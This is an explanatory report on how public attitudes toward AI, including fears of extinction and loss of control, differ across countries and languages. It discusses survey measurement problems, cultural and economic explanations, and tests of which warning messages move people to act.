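### How researchers test whether a question travels

Measurement equivalence is the condition that a survey question measures the same thing in every language the survey uses. A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

answer = a + b × worry

Here *a* is the answer people would give if they had no worry, and *b* is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of worry. Suppose people in two countries are equally worried, at 5 on a ten-point scale, and *b* is 1 in both. If *a* is 2 in the first country and 0 in the second, the first will average 7 and the second 5. A newspaper comparing these averages would report a difference in worry that does not exist.

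To test for this, researchers ask several questions about the same feeling and compare the patterns of answers across countries. First they check that, in every country, people who give a worried answer to one question tend to give worried answers to the others. Next they check whether each question has the same *b* in every country. If it does, they can compare relationships, such as whether worry rises with age. They can compare national averages only if *a* is also the same, and surveys often fail this last check.

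Testing whether "nervous" measures the same feeling in Hindi, Portuguese and English requires at least three questions about worry, and preferably more. Pew's published results include one question about feelings towards AI. Ipsos has one about nervousness and one about excitement, which measure different feelings. Researchers therefore can't run the test on these results.

A common reason why *a* differs is that people in different countries have different habits when answering surveys. In some countries, people are more likely to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, perhaps out of politeness. In others, they tend to choose the middle of a scale.

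Answers to one Ipsos question hint at the first habit. Ipsos asked how comfortable people were with AI doing various tasks, including targeted disinformation campaigns. In India 74% said they were comfortable with AI doing this, compared with 82% for taking restaurant orders. In China the figures were 78% and 89%. Swedes distinguished between the tasks much more sharply, at 16% and 55%, and Brazilians were in between, at 47% and 68%. It is hard to believe that three-quarters of well-off Indians welcome disinformation. Some may have thought the question was about fighting it, and others may have clicked "comfortable" all the way down the list. The same people answered the question about nervousness, so those answers may be unreliable too.

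Other evidence counts against a general tendency among Indians to agree with survey statements. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was high everywhere, but India and South Africa had the lowest averages. If Indians tended to agree regardless of the statement, India's average should have been near the top.

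The same survey also used a method that a habit of agreeing affects much less, because respondents had to choose between two options. They saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked the one they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether rules were national or international.

Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. This preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to distinguish reliably from chance, yet people there were among those who agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. People can evidently want AI regulated without wanting safety to come before innovation, so a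 translator who treats support for regulation as proof that readers put safety first will misjudge Chinese readers.

A tendency to avoid extreme answers is harder to detect in the published figures. In South Korea, 61% of people told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in any country, and 55% said the same in Japan. This could reflect a preference for the middle answer. When Ipsos offered South Koreans no middle answer, 74% said AI products excited them and only 22% disagreed, so they did have opinions.

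Japan also has the highest share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, at 53%, and the lowest share who told Ipsos they understood what it is, at 48%. People can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, but Japanese respondents may also be slower than others to say they understand a subject. A writer who took the 48% literally might therefore explain too much.

Researchers have several ways to check for such habits:

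- They can give half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If 63% agree that AI makes them nervous and 60% of a matching group agree that it leaves them calm, many people are simply agreeing.
- They can ask everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary person, such as a clerk who thinks about AI once a week and then forgets it. If Indians rate the clerk as more nervous than Brazilians do, researchers can adjust the answers that people give about themselves.
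- They can give bilingual people one of two language versions at random. Any large difference must then come from the wording or from something else about using that language.

A small group can do the last of these. Forty bilingual volunteers are too few to detect a difference of a few points, but they can tell the translator that *nervoso* sounds angry.

Reports can also distort answers after a survey is over, even within one language. In Ipsos' *On World Environment Day, 71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental* (2026), 63% of Indians admit that they do not always check what AI tells them. Ipsos' longer report on India describes 63% as fully trusting AI to deliver without any need to check. These are apparently the same answers, presented first as a bad habit and then as confidence. A campaigner would write a different leaflet depending on which version they read.

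### Questions about extinction and loss of control

None of the figures so far measures worry about human extinction. A person who is nervous about AI products may be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a camera in the office. Surveys about the worst outcomes are much rarer, and most cover rich Western countries.

The best recent comparison is a Public First poll for the news organisation Politico, taken between 13 and 15 September 2026 and reported in Ukrainian in Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (roughly, "People want to slow AI down", 2026). Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, namely Canada, France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each country, between 55% and 65% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or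 non-existent. On average across the six countries, 12% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

The majority that most news stories reported includes people who answered "moderate." About a quarter of people chose that answer, which could mean anything from one chance in a hundred to one in three. Without them, roughly a third of people across the six countries, which is still a lot, saw a substantial risk or near-certain destruction.

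The six countries differ less about extinction than about AI products. The highest and lowest shares of people who see at least a moderate risk of extinction are ten points apart. In the Ipsos survey, the share who are nervous about AI products ranges from 41% in Germany to 67% in Canada, a spread of 26 points. The extinction poll came shortly after warnings from people in the AI industry, which may have temporarily brought the countries' answers closer together. Still, there is little reason to assume that the extinction argument is familiar in some of these six countries and strange in others.

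Public First also asked whether to pause the development of more powerful AI or continue for the sake of the benefits. Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally") gives support for a pause in six countries, ranging from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. It also says that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but by its own figures only the United Kingdom passed half. The title describes global panic, although all six countries are Western and most of the answers were well short of panic. A Romanian and a Ukrainian could read about the same poll and form quite different ideas of how frightened people are.

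In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed students at China's two most prestigious universities, 518 at Peking and 510 at Tsinghua. They recruited respondents through online platforms open only to current students and paid them small sums. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, while 64% disagreed. The researchers had closely translated their question from an American YouGov poll, in which 17% of adults thought AI was very likely to cause extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely.

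The comparison between 17% and 44% is weak. The students could agree or disagree, while the Americans rated how likely extinction was. Students at elite universities also differ from the general public in any country. And the American figure depends on wording. The research group Rethink Priorities got lower estimates when it asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years.

The result was very different when the students ranked possible causes of human extinction. AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, as it had when Rethink Priorities asked Americans a nearly identical question. Ranking removes the effect of any tendency to agree with every statement, because respondents can't put everything first, and in this ranking the difference between the countries disappeared. The students still showed concern about existential risk from AI. When asked which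 AI risks concerned them most, they put only surveillance first more often.

Among the students, 35% agreed with a six-month pause in developing large AI systems and 43% disagreed, while 58% to 61% of Americans had supported a pause in YouGov's polls. Most of the students (85%) also wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. A reader asked how often Chinese people say that the government should regulate anything at all, but the researchers had found no Chinese survey with such a question. Without that baseline, the 85% may reflect attitudes to government as much as attitudes to AI.

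The survey's researchers replaced "transformative AI", which means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, with a Chinese phrase for "frontier AI", because that phrase was more common. Chinese readers understood it more easily, but "frontier" describes how advanced a system is rather than how it affects the world. The survey is also more than two years old, so the students were judging much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

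Zhang and Johnson list loss of control among the most common fears in the larger Public First survey, along with job losses and misuse. Many people described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. The survey included people in Brazil, Nigeria and Vietnam, so the idea may already be familiar outside the West, but the published summary does not break these fears down by country.

### Which differences hold up

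Pew and Ipsos agree moderately well about which countries worry most. Across the 22 countries in both surveys, the correlation between Pew's share who are more concerned and Ipsos's share who are nervous is about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Among the 15 countries where Ipsos considers its sample representative, the correlation rises to about 0.6. This is further evidence that the choice of sample affects the results, though 15 countries are too few for a precise estimate.

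The safest conclusion is that people in rich English-speaking countries are unusually negative about AI. The United States, Canada and Australia rank near the top for worry and near the bottom for excitement in both the Pew and Ipsos surveys. Public First found Americans and Canadians the most negative of all, and Mandate found Americans and Britons more negative than continental Europeans. The United Kingdom is a partial exception, since Pew found Britons no more concerned than Spaniards or Argentines.

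English-speaking campaigners have reason to be cautious about translating a warning that works in London or Washington. It reaches people there who already dislike AI, and most other audiences will start out less hostile.

South Koreans are favourable on balance in both surveys, and the Ipsos sample there is representative. Worry is also low in Japan in both surveys, with 28% more concerned than excited in one and 31% nervous in the other. The level of excitement there is less certain, at 16% in one survey and 47% in the other.

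Indians are more favourable towards AI than Americans when people have to weigh the good against the bad. This is true in the surveys by Pew and Public First, in Ipsos's question about benefits and drawbacks, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's choices between proposals. But the two countries are only one point apart on nervousness, so an Indian campaigner can't assume that readers are calm. Many of the better-off readers, at least, are both nervous and hopeful, and a text that treats AI as simply bad will contradict their hopes.

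Results for Brazil and Indonesia differ between surveys. Brazilians are among the most worried people in the Pew survey, below average for nervousness in the Ipsos survey and among the most positive in the Public First survey. Indonesians appear enthusiastic in the Ipsos survey but more worried than excited in the Pew survey.

Italy's results are the most puzzling, because Ipsos considers its Italian sample representative. Half of Italians told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, as many as in the United States. A year later, 45% told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous and 47% that they were excited. In Mandate's survey, 45% were neutral or undecided. Age may explain part of the difference between Pew and Ipsos, since Pew found that 58% of Italians aged 50 and over were more concerned, and Ipsos interviewed nobody over 74. Another possible explanation is that many Italians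 have no firm opinion and give whichever answer the question makes easiest.

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, found similar uncertainty even in the United States and the United Kingdom, which have the most surveys. People there may be more concerned than optimistic, but the balance varies between surveys, and many people express both.

A group writing for one country would learn more from a small survey of its intended readers than from another global ranking. The survey should ask about concern and excitement separately and then ask which is stronger, so that the group can compare its results with both Pew and Ipsos. It should also include a question about extinction or loss of control, especially outside the West, because none of the surveys above put the same extinction question to representative samples in both rich and poor countries.

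## Why countries differ: culture, history, income and politics

Surveys show that opinions of AI differ between countries, but not why. Researchers and journalists have suggested money, trust in government, history, religion and films as causes. The cause matters to anyone planning a campaign, because some of these can change quickly. If Indonesians like AI because they expect it to make them richer, widespread job losses could change their minds within a year. Attitudes shaped by centuries of religious thought would change more slowly.

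### Income and economic hope

People in poorer countries tend to expect more good from AI. In the survey behind Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, half of people in emerging economies think the benefits outweigh the risks. In advanced economies, 38% think so and 37% think the reverse. People in emerging economies are also more likely to say that they have already benefited from AI. Views of the risks differ much less between countries in this survey, although Ipsos's figures on nervousness vary a good deal.

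The countries where people expect AI to help the national economy are mostly those where people say it excites them. Ipsos (2026) found that 77% of people in China and 65% in India expect AI to improve their country's economy, while in Australia and New Zealand more people expect harm than benefit. Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their economy worse, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. National figures can't show whether hope for the economy causes the excitement. People who already like AI may simply answer every question about it favourably.

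Simple economic explanations do not fit South Korea well. It is a rich country where most people say AI excites them, yet only 14% think it will improve the job market and 55% think it will make the job market worse. Evidently, people can be excited about AI even if they expect it to hurt the job market.

Income by itself is also a poor explanation. Ipsos found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI, though people in richer countries are often the most nervous. Some other difference between rich and poor countries must explain this. Recent growth is a plausible candidate, because people who have watched technology improve daily life for twenty years have good reason to expect further improvement. China, for example, had no high-speed railway in 2003 and had 50,000 km of it by 2025. Many Chinese people went from cash to paying by phone without ever holding a bank card.

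Americans have less reason to think the gains from AI will reach them. Ipsos attributes their pessimism to widespread distrust and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Among American workers, 49% say AI has saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62% across 32 countries. American workers are also less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally, so fear for their own jobs explains less of their pessimism than one might think.

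The contrast between rich and poor countries is probably weaker than it looks, because Ipsos's samples in poorer countries over-represent educated city dwellers, who have benefited most from economic growth.

### Trust in government and freedom to criticise

People may also worry less about AI if they trust someone to control it. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical about both.

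Trust can affect attitudes to AI in more than one way. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes a "stewardship" pathway, in which people welcome AI because they trust their institutions to manage it, and a "substitution" pathway, in which people welcome AI because they distrust the humans it might replace. For example, someone who has to bribe a clerk for every permit may prefer to deal with a machine. So campaigners can't tell from a country's low trust in officials whether its people will fear AI or prefer it.

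Flanders and Nungsari used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 national samples to find which characteristics predicted whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor overall and among the strongest in every national sample. Trust in institutions separated supporters from critics only among some kinds of respondents. The survey never asked whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution, so it can't show how trust and views of AI are linked. The result on science is more robust, but it mostly raises the question of why some countries are keener on science.

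A further problem in China is that the government promotes AI and limits criticism of it. The blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) excerpts a *New York Times* report by Vivian Wang on why Chinese people seem so unworried. Some of the reasons Wang gives are practical. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have concentrated on everyday uses, so people notice the benefits while unemployment and inequality still feel remote. The government has also published a plan for AI to reach 90% of society by 2030. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in nineteenth-century England.

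Censorship could affect surveys by making respondents hide their worries, or by keeping bad news from them so that they worry less. A list experiment could help separate these effects. Researchers show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I am afraid of what AI will do to people like me". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any one of them. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who are afraid. If that share is much higher than the share who admit to fear when asked directly, people are hiding their fear.

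Censorship can't be the whole explanation, since Indians and South Koreans are also enthusiastic and can complain about AI in public. Some Chinese respondents also told KPMG about their concerns. Loss of control is not a forbidden subject in China, because Xi Jinping has warned Communist Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control".

### The "last bus"

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian (2026) argues instead that much of what looks like enthusiasm for AI in China is fear of being left behind. She notes that youth unemployment there is close to 17% and that about half of the people in one survey expect AI to replace jobs, yet 95% say they are willing to accept it.

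Her answer goes back to the 1990s, when China opened its state-owned industries to market competition. In 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic firms and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector. The losses were heaviest in the industrial north-east, where half of the 300,000 industrial workers in Shenyang's Tiexi district lost their jobs. They had belonged to a *danwei*, a work unit that supplied housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, so they lost most of their social world along with their wages. The government set up retraining centres, tax breaks and living allowances, but the money was often too little or never arrived.

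Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Some people got rich while others became worse off, and many concluded that those who became worse off had been lazy or unskilled. Official language about self-improvement encouraged this view. Officials also presented the reforms as inevitable, which made adapting quickly seem the only sensible response.

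The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that each new opportunity may be the final one and that anyone who misses it will get no help. Qian traces it through a series of crazes. Around 2000 the craze was for learning English, and tens of thousands of people shouted phrases together in stadiums. In the late 2010s it was for learning to code, and in 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

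Qian argues that common survey questions cannot separate this fear from real enthusiasm. People who agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may enjoy using it, or they may see it as many Chinese people saw English, as beneficial because everyone has to have it. They may also be thinking of the country rather than themselves. The economist Huihua Nie has compared the layoffs to major surgery that the patient needed to survive, and a respondent could see AI the same way while expecting to be among the people it hurts. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, especially among people who did well out of the 1990s, and that one person can feel fear and enthusiasm at once.

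This is a good explanation of how the same survey answer could hide opposite feelings. It is much less certain that the layoffs are the cause. The crowded courses and queues fit Qian's account, but they also fit ordinary curiosity, and as she points out, Americans pay for AI classes too. Ipsos found that 79% of people in China do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, which is what we would expect of people who feel they have no choice. But the figure was 76% in Indonesia and 72% in Malaysia, and neither country went through China's state-sector layoffs. (Indonesia did have an economic collapse of its own in 1998.)

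Ipsos's separate ratings of excitement and nervousness are also some evidence against Qian's claim that fear drives Chinese enthusiasm for AI. If it did, nervousness should be high in China too, but Ipsos describes Indians and Thais as just as positive as the Chinese and much more nervous. Qian could reply that the question is about AI products, and that people who feel calm about a chatbot may still fear a colleague who uses it better than they do.

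A survey could test the idea more directly by asking whether people would welcome a pause in AI development that applied to everybody. People who embrace AI only because others are doing so should be relieved by a pause, while real enthusiasts should be disappointed. The nearest existing evidence is the survey of students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, more of whom opposed a six-month pause than supported one. That points towards enthusiasm, but students at elite universities have less reason than most to fear being left behind.

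Researchers could also compare people whose parents lost state jobs in the 1990s with people of the same age, education and city whose parents kept theirs. If Qian is right, the children of laid-off workers should be more afraid of falling behind and therefore quicker to adopt AI. Finding no difference would weaken her explanation but not refute it, because she thinks the mentality has spread to every class and region. If it has, hardly any survey could now trace where it came from.

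Whether the fear exists may matter more to a campaigner than where it began. If it does exist, a leaflet warning that AI will take people's jobs could lead readers to take an AI course instead of signing a petition.

### What people want from AI

Psychologists have looked for cultural causes in how people see themselves. People with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as part of their surroundings and adjusting to them. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that people with an independent model would want to control AI, while people with an interdependent model would want to connect with it.

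The researchers first checked that the groups they planned to compare did differ. They showed 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people pictures of a person and an environment joined by arrows of different sizes. Participants chose the picture closest to their ideal, on a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants.

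The main study had 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six future uses of AI, such as running a home, teaching or protecting wildlife. They rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They then chose between nine pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI, for instance one with autonomy and one with little. The table gives some of the results, with the choices converted into percentages.

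| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connecting with AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI that sets the terms on which it deals with people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The question about control is the most relevant to warnings about loss of control, and it produced the smallest of the main differences. Group membership explained 5% of the variation in answers about control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. The Chinese average for control was also well above the middle of the scale, so these results give no reason to think Chinese readers don't care about it. The results suggest that a machine acting on its own initiative may not sound sinister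 to them, so a writer who expects the word "autonomous" to alarm people may have to explain what could go wrong.

The study is small, and the groups differed in other ways. The Chinese participants were younger (32 on average, compared with 40 for the European Americans), and 70% of them were men. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. They couldn't adjust for language, because the Americans answered in English and the Chinese in Chinese, so some of the gap may come from the words for "control" and "connection". The six uses were also harmless, and people who want a friendly, independent home assistant wouldn't necessarily accept a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

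A larger pair of studies by Folk, Wu and Heine, summarised by the psychology news site PsyPost, had broadly similar results. The first compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 of European descent at a Canadian university. Both groups expected to enjoy talking to a friend much more than to a chatbot, but the gap was smaller among the East Asian students. The second found more favourable attitudes to chatbots among adults in China and Japan than in the United States. The researchers attributed much of the difference to a greater tendency in East Asia to see technology as humanlike. However, participants judged imagined conversations and may react differently to real ones.

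Other researchers asked people about a chatbot they had actually talked to, and the divide between East and West disappeared. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), people in Japan and South Korea fell into the same group as Americans and Germans, with an average score of 3.29 for how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The average was 3.98 in a second group of Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. This division looks more like one between richer and poorer countries than between Asia and the West.

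People's actions may differ from their stated views. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* describes experiments in which people decide whether to cooperate with a partner. Earlier studies found that people readily take advantage of a partner they know is a machine. The newer experiments showed that this is not true in every country, so cultural differences extend to behaviour. But how fairly someone treats a machine in a game is weak evidence of whether they want governments to restrict AI.

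### Are the Japanese unafraid of robots?

The most popular cultural explanation concerns Japan, whose indigenous religion, Shinto, holds that spirits can inhabit natural things and objects, a belief known as animism. If a stone can have a spirit, the argument goes, so can a robot, and there is no reason to fear it. Christianity, Judaism and Islam instead set humans apart from the rest of creation, so a humanlike machine seems to trespass on God's work. *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, an essay on the MIT Media Lab website, traces a version of this argument to a Japanese professor at a meeting in the late 1980s. The essay adds that the West's history of industrial-scale slavery may have shaped its fear of robots. It mistakenly calls Shinto Japan's official religion, a status it lost in 1945.

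*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) tested whether the Japanese like robots more than Americans do, by comparing 237 staff at Osaka University with 479 at Indiana University in the United States. Since 95% of the Japanese group were men, the fairest comparison is between men. Both groups of men preferred people to robots, but the Americans' preference was about half a point stronger on a seven-point scale. Japanese men also felt warmer towards robots than American men did, by about half a point on an 11-point scale.

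People might give the answer they think their culture expects, so the researchers added a test based on reaction times. Participants pressed one of two keys to sort pictures of robots and people, and pleasant and unpleasant words. People usually respond faster when two things they associate share a key. Japanese and American men had identical average scores, and both groups associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots. In a similar test with pictures of weapons, both groups linked weapons more with robots than with people, and the link was slightly stronger among the Americans. The Japanese participants had far more experience of robots, but this had not made their feelings very different from the Americans'.

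MacDorman and colleagues describe an earlier six-country study by Bartneck and colleagues that found the reverse of the stereotype. American participants were the most positive about interacting with robots, and Japanese participants were worried about robots' effect on society. The study recruited some participants through online robot forums, so its results are weak evidence about whole populations.

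In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot in 13 short stories. In one, a person keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. The Japanese participants objected more, by about half a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more strongly than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time.

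In this study, the Japanese participants were no more animistic than the Americans and reported no more exposure to robots or stories about them. Animism may still work differently in the two countries, since Japanese participants with more animistic habits cared more about robots, while in the United States the relationship was weak and negative. The researchers also left out a set of questions closely tied to Shinto, so they may have missed part of what makes Japanese animism distinctive. Religious belief had only small effects. The clearest difference in values was that Americans were more likely to put humans at the centre of the world, and those who did so cared less about robots.

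Even a strong result here would not show that the Japanese are unafraid of AI, because a person can think it wrong to kick a robot and still fear what robots might do. Beliefs about humanity's special place also can't explain fear of AI in general. Most Nigerians are Christian or Muslim, yet Nigerians were the most positive of 15 nationalities in Public First's survey. Flanders and Nungsari found the most favourable average opinion of AI in a group of religious and traditional countries.

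Many roboticists in Japan do give the Shinto explanation. MacDorman and colleagues report that researchers there often mentioned animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it. Gray (2026) heard roboticists cite Shinto, Buddhism and friendly fictional robots in similar ways, and treats this as how particular groups of them explain and justify their work. The philosopher Makoto Kureha also argues against the animism theory in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots", 2021). Some scholars suspect that Japan's image as a robot nation owes a lot to deliberate government policy.

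Another, more ordinary explanation is job security. MacDorman and colleagues write that Japanese companies usually retrained their workers when they brought in robots, while American companies more often dismissed them. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States, and its workers had little reason to associate robots with losing a job. This would make Japan's experience almost the opposite of north-eastern China's. It also suggests that Japanese calm could fade if office workers start losing their jobs to AI.

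### Stories about machines

Fiction is another common explanation for these differences. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which the machines revolt, and films such as *The Terminator* repeat the plot. In Japan the most famous robot is Astro Boy, a comic-book hero who has human emotions and fights crime. The Japanese film *Sayonara* (2015) shows an android reading poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. Ge and colleagues contrast it with American films and quote an American critic who found it dreary.

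The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. American audiences also have friendly robots like R2-D2, and Astro Boy's maker rejects him. Ikari and colleagues found no difference between the two countries in exposure to robots and robot-related media, which presumably weakens the idea that Japanese stories made people fond of robots. However, they suggest that people may not count characters like Doraemon, a robot cat who behaves much like a person, as robots. Influence could also run the other way, with studios making the films that audiences already want.

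The Global AI Narratives project at Cambridge holds workshops with local experts to study how different societies imagine AI. Translators can learn from this work which stories readers are likely to know, and what they will picture when they hear about a machine that escapes control. But it can't show how much those stories change people's opinions. To find that out, researchers would have to show different stories to randomly chosen groups and measure their views afterwards, preferably some weeks later. None of the studies of Japan above did this.

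The evidence for fiction as a cause is weak. A translator still needs to know the local stories, because a reference to *The Terminator* may remind one reader of a serious danger and another of a silly film.

### A language is not a nation

National averages hide large differences between people. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within them. Secular thinking was associated with a better opinion of AI in one group and, less certainly, with a worse one in another.

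Ge and colleagues found substantial differences among people who share a country and a language, which translation can't explain. African Americans scored 0.53 points higher than European Americans on the importance of connecting with AI, nearly half the gap between European Americans and Chinese participants. Moving to another country may also matter. In Folk, Wu and Heine's Canadian study, students of East Asian descent born in Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot slightly less than those born elsewhere.

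Countries that share a language can differ more in their attitudes to AI than countries that don't. Ipsos found that AI excites 61% of people in Singapore, where English is the main language of government and schools, but 36% in Australia. Nigeria and the United States also share English, and they were near opposite ends of Public First's survey. An English text written for Americans may therefore need adapting for readers in Lagos, even though it needs no translation.

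A single Chinese version of a warning about AI could reach someone in Shenyang whose parents lost their factory jobs, someone in Shenzhen whose parents made money in the boom, and someone in Singapore whose family history includes neither. A line about machines replacing workers will mean something different to each. The writer should decide which of these readers the text is for before choosing examples.

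## Choosing the argument and the speaker for a local audience

A warning about AI can open with job loss, teenage loneliness or human extinction. Many advocates lead with the argument that convinced them, which has usually been extinction. Others first find out what their audience already worries about, then look for a real connection between that worry and AI, and test a few versions of the message before spending money on any of them.

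Worry alone is a poor guide to choosing an argument, because a campaign needs people to act. Someone can tell a pollster that AI companions are ruining friendship and never sign a petition about it. Researchers have therefore started to test, mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom, which messages make people want to act.

### Seismic's survey and message test

The most influential work comes from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. But when respondents rated a list of social problems, they put AI well below war, climate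 change and unemployment. Seismic concluded that few people treat AI as a separate issue, and that people care about it when it affects something they already care about.

A worry that two countries share can be more common in one than in the other. Half of Americans said that a partner's deep emotional or romantic relationship with an AI would be the same as infidelity, compared with 37% of French people. An American leaflet about chatbots breaking up marriages would probably need a different opening in France.

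Seismic also looked for groups that were likely to act. Each of 15 questions asked respondents to place themselves between two opposed statements. The researchers combined overlapping questions into a few scales, then used a statistical model to sort people with similar scores into 20 clusters. They picked out five that were worried about AI and unusually active in politics. Among these five, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own white-collar jobs. The "World Guardians" are slightly older and better off, and they worry more about future generations than about their own work. The clusters pool all five countries, so a campaigner in Poland can't assume that either group is common there.

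The message test came later and covered only Americans. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 18 messages to 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

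Fifteen screens of four messages make 60 showings per person, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample. The simplest way to score the answers is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

A message that people picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times out of 3,500 would score 0.2. A score of zero means people picked the message as most and least compelling equally often. Because respondents have to choose, a habit of agreeing has little effect on the ranking.

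Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and the three about children were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract lists it last in every group. The theme mattered more than the style, though for jobs and children a direct statement of the risk worked better than storytelling or an appeal to what other people think.

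Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the extinction argument did poorly. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to what relates to their own lives. These effects are well known from other subjects, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of them in warnings about AI.

The ranking is relative, so one theme had to come last even if every message was persuasive. There was no comparison group that saw no message. Each theme also rested on only three sentences, so one bad sentence could greatly lower its score. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the average. Without it, the theme scored about zero. The extinction theme might also have scored higher with better sentences.

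The test measured which messages people preferred, but it didn't ask them to sign anything. In Seismic's own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Qian's "last bus" account would predict this reaction in China, and it apparently exists in America too. A message about jobs could therefore rank first and still lead readers to retrain rather than take political action.

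### Do other tests agree?

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure action as well as preference. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes experiments in which different groups read about different harms and then can take a real action, such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results of the lab's March 2026 trial on 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

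The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the index to the leading harm, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign.

The British and American results both support not opening with extinction, but they differ on what to open with instead. Seismic never tested environmental harm, which came far ahead of jobs in Britain. The advice not to open with extinction therefore has better support than the advice to open with jobs, and neither has been tested in Portuguese or Hindi.

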